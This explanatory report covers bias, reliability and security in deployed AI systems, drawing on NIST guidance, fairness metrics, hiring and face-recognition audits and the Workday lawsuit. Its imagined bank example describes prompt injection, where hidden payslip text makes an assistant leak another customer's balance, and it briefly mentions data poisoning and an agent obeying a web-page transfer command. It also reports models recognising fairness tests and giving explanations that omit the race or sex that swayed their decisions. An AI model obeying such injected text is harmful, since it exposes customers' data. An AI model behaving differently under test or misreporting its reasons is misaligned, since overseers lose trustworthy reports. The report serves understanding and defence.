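# Bias and trustworthiness in deployed AI systems, and how they differ from security risks

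## What do trustworthiness, bias, reliability and security mean for an AI system?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer questions, rank people and recommend decisions. These systems can harm people in ordinary use by treating one group worse than another or giving wrong answers. They can also cause harm when somebody attacks them. Engineers and regulators mostly discuss the ordinary failures as problems of bias, reliability and trustworthiness, and the attacks as problems of security. These terms come from statistics, law, safety engineering and information security, and their meanings can differ between documents.

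### A loan assistant and its failures

Imagine a bank that puts an AI assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. It answers questions about loans, reads the documents that applicants upload, and sorts applications into those that go to a loan officer and those that get an automatic refusal. The software company that built the assistant is its developer; the bank, which puts it to use, is its deployer. The set-up is realistic. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States, and OCC (2026) names credit decisions and customer service among the uses of AI that its examiners may have to evaluate. (Its framework says "super intelligence" where older US documents say "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order of October 2026.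 The technologies are the same.)

Over one month the assistant goes wrong in three ways. It refers 60 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group to a loan officer, but 42 of every 100 from another group with similar incomes and debts. It tells a customer who asks about repaying a loan early that there is no charge, though the bank's price list has a charge of 1 per cent. And when an applicant uploads a payslip with a hidden instruction, in white text on the white page, to add another customer's address and balance to the reply, the assistant takes these details from the customer files and includes them.

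In all three cases, someone who dealt with the bank in good faith is worse off, and the assistant went on sounding polite and competent. An applicant planned the leak, but nobody planned the wrong fee or the uneven referrals. Anyone with the price list can catch the wrong fee. Detecting the uneven referrals requires counting hundreds of decisions and knowing which group each applicant belongs to, because no single refusal letter shows the pattern.

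The uneven referrals are a case of *harmful bias*, a systematic difference in how a system treats people or groups that causes unjustified harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The wrong fee is a *reliability* failure. It is also a *hallucination*, because a language model produced it and presented it as fact. The leak is a *security failure*, which an *adversary* causes by exploiting a weakness in the system. An adversary is a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, leak or misbehave. The payslip trick is an example of *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. Using intent to distinguish security failures from the others works well enough for these cases, though not everyone agrees with that distinction.

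*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples for agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with other software. The possible harms it lists include an agent that sorts CVs and rejects people from a protected minority, a research agent that puts made-up numbers into a medical report, and an agent that reads a command on a web page to transfer money and carries it out.

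### Trustworthiness and its seven characteristics

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on an AI system. It differs from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, the customer who believed the wrong fee trusted the assistant without good reason.

One list of these properties, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names seven characteristics. It appears in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor, which keeps the core attributes, according to gHale's *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (2026). The right-hand column below applies each of the seven characteristics to the imagined bank.

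| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | At the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | The assistant quotes the right fee, this month and next |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment | No answer leads a borrower to lose a home |
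| Secure and resilient | The system keeps up confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events | Hidden text in a payslip has no effect, and the service comes back after an outage |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, so that someone can answer for the results | Applicants learn that software sorted their file, and where to complain |
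| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output, and what the output means for its purpose | A loan officer can see which figures led to a refusal |
| Privacy-enhanced | Anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information guide the design | The assistant does not infer an illness from a customer's spending |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses harmful bias and discrimination, out of concern for equality and equity | Applicants with similar finances have similar chances |

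The rows overlap, since the leaked balance is a breach of both security and privacy. The wrong fee belongs in the top row and the uneven referrals in the bottom row.

NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, because NIST considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness. A wrong fee is still wrong even if the bank encrypts it, documents it and explains how the model arrived at it. The diagram shows accountability and transparency as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because they bear on all of them.

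Validity and reliability are easily confused. Validity is how well a system suits a particular use, so a developer's tests on general banking questions are poor evidence that the assistant will quote this bank's repayment charges correctly. Reliability is whether the system performs as required over a given time and under given conditions. If the assistant quoted the correct charge in January and still quotes the same figure in June, after the bank has changed its prices, it no longer performs as required, even though nobody has changed the software.

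NIST also puts accuracy and robustness under the same heading. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and NIST wants developers to measure it on test cases that represent the expected conditions of use. Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change. The change may be accidental, such as a crumpled payslip and a bad scan, or made by an adversary, such as the line of white text. Robustness to each kind of change needs separate evidence, because an assistant can handle every bad scan and still obey the hidden line.

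In the same chapter, NIST calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, along with inaccurate systems that are secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent. The characteristics have to be listed separately because success on one is no evidence of success on another. Suppose the bank's engineers close the gap that let the payslip through. The attacker can no longer reach the customer files, but the assistant still refers 42 applicants from one group for every 60 from the other, and it still promises free early repayment. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the medical example of a system that keeps patient data safe from breaches but harms patients through its built-in biases.

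How the characteristics combine is less clear. NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and also that organisations must balance the characteristics against one another, since improving one can weaken another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, which can affect fairness. At the bank, the data would probably be sparsest for the smaller group of applicants. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement in the context of use, and notes that a developer may see the characteristics differently from a deployer. The bank can therefore use the seven characteristics as a list of what to examine, but they don't set limits on unfairness or error.

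### Bias, with or without intent

In statistics, the term "bias" doesn't imply blame. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that it means a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. Suppose the assistant estimates applicants' incomes from their payslips. If it is sometimes 5 per cent too high and sometimes 5 per cent too low, without any pattern, the errors roughly cancel over a thousand applicants. But if it reads the payslips of salaried staff correctly and misses the overtime of hourly workers, all its errors underestimate hourly workers' incomes.

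Some bias is deliberate and welcome. Schwartz and colleagues mention online shops, whose systems model customers' leanings to show them things they may like. US courts use the term *disparate treatment* when a decision treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and *disparate impact* when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others. The uneven referrals could amount to disparate impact even if the assistant never received information about ethnicity.

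NIST sorts the sources of AI bias into three categories:

- *Systemic bias* comes from the practices of institutions and from the wider society. If the bank spent decades turning away people from certain districts, its records carry that history, and a model that learns from the records will tend to repeat it.
- *Computational and statistical bias* arises in data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the people to whom the system will apply. With 50,000 past borrowers from one group and 800 from the other, the model has little to go on for the smaller group.
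- *Human-cognitive bias* lies in how people take in a system's output and fill in what is missing. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* repeats NIST's example of a person's neighbourhood, from which others draw conclusions about that person. A loan officer who sees a low ranking next to a postcode may do the same.

NIST adds that each of these can occur without prejudice, partiality or discriminatory intent, though Schwartz and colleagues note that people can also introduce bias on purpose. An investigator may find no prejudiced programmer at the bank and still have to account for the 42 referrals against 60.

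The remedy also depends on the category of bias. When Schwartz and colleagues wrote, most efforts against AI bias dealt with datasets and algorithms, and they judged that these efforts overlooked human and systemic sources. More data on the smaller group would help with the 800 borrowers, but it would not correct the loan officer's guesswork. Reducing harmful bias also does not by itself make a system fair. In NIST's example, a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

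### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security protects three properties. *Confidentiality* means that secrets stay secret, *integrity* means that nobody tampers with data or the system's behaviour, and *availability* means that the service keeps working. NIST considers an AI system secure if it can maintain all three through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

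The leak at the bank is a loss of confidentiality, but it began with a loss of integrity, because the white text changed what the assistant did and that exposed the data. Other attacks violate only integrity. An applicant might hide text instructing the assistant to rate the application as excellent, or someone might commit *data poisoning* by planting false loan records in the data the developer uses to train the next version. Ghosh and colleagues also describe attacks on availability, in which malformed requests and endless loops use up an agent's resources, so that honest customers get no answer. Their scheme adds authenticity (the parties are who they claim to be) and non-repudiation (a record ties each action to whoever took it).

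Lin and colleagues break a security problem into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. At the bank, the asset is the customer files, and the adversary is the applicant who wrote the hidden line. The vulnerability is that the assistant both treats text in a document as an instruction and can open files unrelated to the application it is processing. The leak requires all of these elements.

A service can also lose these properties by accident. A power cut can make it unavailable, and a clerk's typing error can corrupt the price list. NIST defines *resilience* as the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. It defines security as including resilience as well as the means to avoid, withstand and respond to attacks.

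The wrong fee and the uneven referrals can both occur without a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, even if no secret leaks, nobody tampers with the system and the website stays up. An auditor who checked only for such breaches could pass the assistant despite both problems.

### The trouble with "safety"

The communities that work on AI do not share a single definition of "safety". Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, found that both "safety" and "security" are defined inconsistently. As the table shows, NIST defines "safe" narrowly. Its definition concerns danger to life, health, property and the environment, so the uneven referrals come under fairness instead. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its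 surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. By that definition, the uneven referrals are a safety problem. Lin and colleagues use "safety" only for unintended harm, and they observe that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 extends the word to malicious use as well.

The meaning of "safety" can shift even within one document. Ghosh and colleagues first treat safety and security as separate categories, with bias and hallucination as examples of safety problems. Shortly afterwards, they broaden safety to cover all unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial". The leaked bank balance is a security failure under the first definition but a safety failure under the second.

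The confusion has practical consequences. Qi and colleagues imagine researchers who call for "AI safety" rules and assume these will cover attacks, while the policymakers who draft the rules understand safety as accidents only. Security is then left out without anyone having decided to omit it. The problem is still current, as *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes harmonised terminology among the field's priorities. One way to avoid the confusion is to use another word. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "incidents" to include both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

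From here on, this report uses "safety" only where a source does, and states what that source means by it. Elsewhere, the report uses the narrower terms harmful bias, failures of reliability, and security failures.

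## How do deployed systems come to treat groups of people unequally, and how is it measured?

The imagined bank's assistant refers 60 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group to a loan officer and 42 of every 100 from another, though nobody planned this gap. Several mechanisms can produce such a gap, often together.

### Where the gap comes from

Unrepresentative data is the easiest cause to see. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on past cases. The bank's past borrowers include 50,000 from one group and 800 from the other, so the smaller group makes up 1.6 per cent of that average. Improving accuracy on the larger group by one percentage point adds 500 correct predictions, as many as getting 500 more of the smaller group's 800 borrowers right. Training therefore settles on patterns that suit the majority, and 200 extra mistakes among the 800 lower overall accuracy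 by only 0.4 percentage points. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration. It found that commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

A model learns to predict an outcome called the *label*, which often records a past decision. If the labels are wrong, more data doesn't help. For example, a hiring model may learn from records of whom managers hired. If the managers passed over capable women, those women are labeled as failures, and a model that fits the records perfectly will repeat the managers' decisions. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care by predicting their future costs.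 Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally sick White patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were.

Even if a bank deletes ethnicity from its files, other details can act as a *proxy* for it, such as a postcode, a first name or a school. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others named Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The language models they tested invited the two sets of candidates to interview at different rates. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college can also signal prestige or region. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank when they neutralised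 the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated texts.

A single model can also fail because the same fact predicts different risks for different groups. Suppose a career break adds 6 percentage points to the risk of default for men, who mostly took theirs after losing a job, and nothing for women, who mostly took theirs to raise children. If men account for four of every five past borrowers with a break, a model that ignores sex estimates an average effect of 4.8 points and applies it to everyone with a break, so it overstates the women's risk by 4.8 points. Ignoring sex causes this harm, and the obvious remedy is awkward because it means treating men and women differently.

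The bank's decisions then shape the data for the next version, because the bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. If the model overrates a group, the resulting defaults appear in the data and the next version corrects the error. But if the model underrates a group, the bank turns away people who would have repaid and has no record of those missed repayments, so errors against a group can last longer than errors in its favour.

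Language models also pick up associations from the books and websites they learn to predict, because people write about men and women, or about different ethnic groups, in different terms. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured such associations in an earlier kind of language program and found that names common among White Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans did. Developers now train their models further on people's ratings of the answers, which can weaken or reverse these associations. Someone could also introduce a bias deliberately by tampering with the training data.

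### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure, the *selection-rate ratio*, needs only a count of decisions. It is the share of one group that a system selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. At the bank it is 42/60, or 0.70. In 1978 guidelines on hiring, US federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A low ratio is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified.

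Two other measures depend on who is qualified. The *true-positive rate* is the share of qualified people whom the system selects, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. A system has *equal error rates* if both rates are the same for every group. *Precision* is the share of selected people who are qualified. A system has *equal precision* if this share is the same for every group, so that being selected is equally good evidence that a person is qualified, whichever group they belong to.

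All three demands seem reasonable. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B are qualified. Its screening tool has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 70 |
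| Selected in all | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |
| Precision | 400/450 = 0.89 | 240/310 = 0.77 |

The error rates are equal by construction. The selection-rate ratio is 31/45, or 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule. Precision is also unequal, and an employer who notices this may start to distrust the tool when it recommends candidates from group B.

Making one measure equal across the groups can make another less equal. To raise group B's precision to 0.89 while still finding 240 of its qualified members, the tool must cut the number of unqualified people it selects from 70 to 30. Group B's false-positive rate then drops to 4.3 per cent, against 10 per cent in group A, and the selection-rate ratio falls further, to 0.60. If the employer wants equal selection rates instead, it must select 450 people from group B, which has only 300 qualified members. At least 150 of those selected will be unqualified,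 so the group's precision can't exceed 0.67.

### Why the measures conflict

No cleverer tool would escape this. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), with an identity that follows from the definitions. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate.

The right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 in group A and about 0.43 × 0.29 × 0.8 in group B, and both come to 0.1. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same precision and true-positive rate, their false-positive rates must differ. The main exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because its precision is 1 and both sides of the equation are zero.

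Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for *calibration* within each group, meaning, for example, that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent turn out to have the predicted outcome. They also asked that the average score be the same in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same in both groups for people without it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Equal selection rates are harder still to combine with equal error rates. The share of a group selected is the true-positive rate times the group's base rate *p*, plus the false-positive rate times (1 − *p*). If the groups have equal error rates but unequal base rates, their selection rates can be equal only if the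 tool is useless, selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

The results explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as White defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending.

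One way to choose a measure for a particular use is to consider who bears the error. If a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion, false-positive rates deserve the most weight. For a programme that hands out a benefit, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) to equalise only the true-positive rate, so that qualified people in every group have the same chance of receiving it. Equal true-positive rates are compatible with equal precision, as the first repair above shows. Precision matters most to someone who must act on each recommendation, such as the bank's loan officer.

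Brian Hedden doubts that unequal error rates prove unfairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines two rooms of people, each person carrying a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor that uses each coin's exact chance treats everyone alike. Yet if the rooms hold different mixes of coins, its error rates and precision differ between the rooms. The example rules out every measure he examines as a requirement for fairness, except calibration within groups.

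Hedden's case depends on knowing the true chances, and employers seldom know them. If the figures of 50 and 30 per cent qualified came from past managers' ratings, the difference may partly reflect the managers' prejudice, which would distort both error rates and precision. The selection-rate ratio doesn't use the label, so it is the safer first check when labels are suspect. Error rates are more informative when the label is a verifiable fact, such as whether two photographs show the same person.

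### Language models that screen résumés

Researchers test recruiters for discrimination by sending out applications that are identical except for the name. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that White-sounding names brought 50 per cent more callbacks from US employers than Black-sounding names. The same method works on a language model and costs far less.

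Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models for bias in hiring. They built 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements. Both applications in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They asked each model whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. A gap can come only from pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names; nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

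Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, shows no clear gap on either measure. They did not test that explanation, and they used only one model to represent the period before 2024.

Karvonen and Marks had found the same reversal a year earlier, with larger gaps. They told each model not to discriminate, which kept the gaps close to zero when the prompt was bare. Then they added realistic hiring details, which were the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with freely available weights, grew from 2 points to 11. The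 bias stayed about the same size when they removed the phrases about diversity from the company description.

Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either. They were able to reduce bias by changing models' internal states. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states for texts about the two groups, treated that difference as a direction, and shifted every internal state to the midpoint along it. Every gap between groups fell below 2.5 points, while the models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

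*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., November 2026) found that AI models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. The audit made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Besides the name, the wording also differed, with words such as "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. In a test on 300 résumés and four models that held the wording constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models for the ordinary recruiter and in one for the senior expert. The male-typed wording raised it in every case. Much of the gap is therefore a response to how people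 describe men and women. The models tested were also older ones, including GPT-3.5.

Newer models show less evidence of unequal treatment. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using profiles that differed only in the name. The models rated candidates one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, candidates with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 ranks, an effect at least as large as any group difference.

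Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what they thought the requests were for. When shown one profile under four names, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time, and they always ranked all four candidates equal. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Because the ties make this undisguised test uninformative, the ranking results come from a disguised version that mixed profiles of different quality. The models identified that version as a test only 2 per cent of the time.

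These findings are more consistent than they first appear, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without a company description or a quota, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair under those conditions. None of these audits tested the newest models with the more realistic prompts that include those details. Results can differ even for the same model. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the test by Gao and colleagues, while the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran pooled, including Qwen, showed no detectable gap in yes-or-no decisions. An employer can't infer the bias of its own screening tool from a published audit of the underlying model, so it has to test the tool with its own prompts and applicants.

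### Police face recognition

Face recognition allows a cleaner test because the testers know whether two photographs show the same person. British police search a database of custody photographs for the face of an unknown suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software used for those searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory, a UK measurement institute, had images of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the set and 3,914 for people who weren't.

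With no threshold, or minimum similarity score for a match, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold also returns somebody when the suspect isn't in the database. The operator sets a threshold to prevent this, and the results then differ between groups.

| Threshold | Searches with this result | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right person found | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |
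| 0.9 | False match | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | Right person found | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.8 | False match | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | Right person found | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | False match | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

With a strict threshold, the software is more likely to miss Black people who are in the database. With a looser one, it finds nearly everybody, but false matches are more common for some groups than others. Averages by ethnicity hide how high the false match rate is for Black women. At a threshold of 0.8, 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women gave a false match, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for White women.

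A false match harms the person whose custody picture wrongly comes up, who may become a suspect and is usually from the same group as the person in the suspect's photograph. How often this happens also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated the results at 0.7 as if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women then made up 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates, compared with about 1 per cent of arrests, and White men made up 29 per cent, compared with 69 per cent of arrests. The laboratory tested only the software, mostly with good photographs, and did not measure how many false matches a trained officer would catch.

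Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known of the problem for more than a year. After a warning in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches with a possible match dropped from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. Some of the lost matches would have been false, but the council's documents don't show how many. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, responded that trained officers review every result. The documents mention no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

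The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Cognitec responded in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that upgrades since version 5.5 have significantly reduced bias. The current version is 5.9.

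The Home Office has bought a different algorithm for a new national service. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups, but the episode of 2024 shows that police might not use such settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that group differences also depended on settings in software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Group differences were not significant at a threshold of 55, which police have used, but differences in false alerts were significant at 50. The result at 55 is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three volunteers triggered a false alert at that threshold, too few to reveal a difference.

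Unequal performance extends beyond British software. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that group differences persist in NIST's continuing tests of programs that compare two photographs. In November, the UK government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

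### Mobley v. Workday

People who suspect that a deployed system has rejected them have almost no information to start from, unlike laboratory testers, who know the inputs. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in federal court in San Francisco in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features and was rejected every time, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Three more named applicants have joined him. The plaintiffs claim discrimination by race, age, disability and, since 2026, sex. Their claims concern the software's ordinary operation, and they don't allege a break-in, tampering or a trick by a rival applicant.

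Workday doesn't hire for its customers, so the court first had to decide whether applicants could sue it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that in July 2024 the court let the claim go forward on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. The applicants alleged that Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others, which is traditionally a recruiter's task. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and drops everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet has no part in the decision.

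In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action open to rejected applicants aged 40 and over. As before, the court included people whose applications went through Workday's AI features and excluded those whom an employer screened only by its own criteria.

In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin widened the case in some respects. She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability to proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by Sellers, it said that its software considers applicants' qualifications and ignores protected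 traits. The proxy claim challenges this defence, since an employment gap looks like a fact about qualifications but may reflect a disability.

The applicants have difficulty proving bias. To calculate a selection-rate ratio, they need to know who applied, who went forward and which group each person belonged to. In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely. The restrictions that protect confidentiality therefore also keep the applicants from getting the data they need. The court also held that Workday's own bias tests of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, are privileged because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice.

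By September 2026 the applicants were also asking to bring the other claims as a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It opposes the class and wants the court to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. The three features at issue came from two companies, learned from different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. Workday also argues that, for the great majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

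Two of its arguments concern measurement. The first is that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained contains no ages. The second is that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that comparison is sound, it weakens the case against the AI. But people who joined a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer, so a real test would need the rejection rates for all applicants.

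No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, whether the company acted as the employers' agent, or whether any difference between groups comes from its algorithms or from what employers asked for. The hearing on the class and the collective is set for 9 March 2027.

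## Why do AI systems give wrong answers, and how often?

A single error, such as the wrong fee the bank's assistant quoted, doesn't show how often the assistant errs or whether it would give the next customer the same answer. Reliability, like bias, has to be measured repeatedly, and a system can be unreliable in several ways.

### Kinds of unreliability

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one, which is how *hallucinations* arise. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions a user supplied. If the assistant was given the price list and still promised free repayment, it made a faithfulness error. If it answered from what it learned in training, it made a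 factuality error. The two rates can differ widely. On the Arabic questions of *HalluScore* (2026), which tend to provoke hallucinations, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a factual error rate of 25 per cent and a faithfulness error rate below 1 per cent.

A model's confidence in its answers, like a risk score, should be calibrated, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and less so after *post-training*, in which developers turn it into an assistant. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a similar change in four families of small open models. Training on preferences between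 answers widened the gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy by 9 percentage points.

A system can also answer differently when somebody rewords the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six openly available models on concepts that don't exist. The models answered wrongly 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether such a concept existed, but made something up 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant, which implies that it has a meaning.

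An AI system can perform worse when the cases it is used on differ from its training data, a difference statisticians call *distribution shift*. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63 per cent, where chance would give 50 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Part of the gap may come from a different definition of sepsis rather than different patients.

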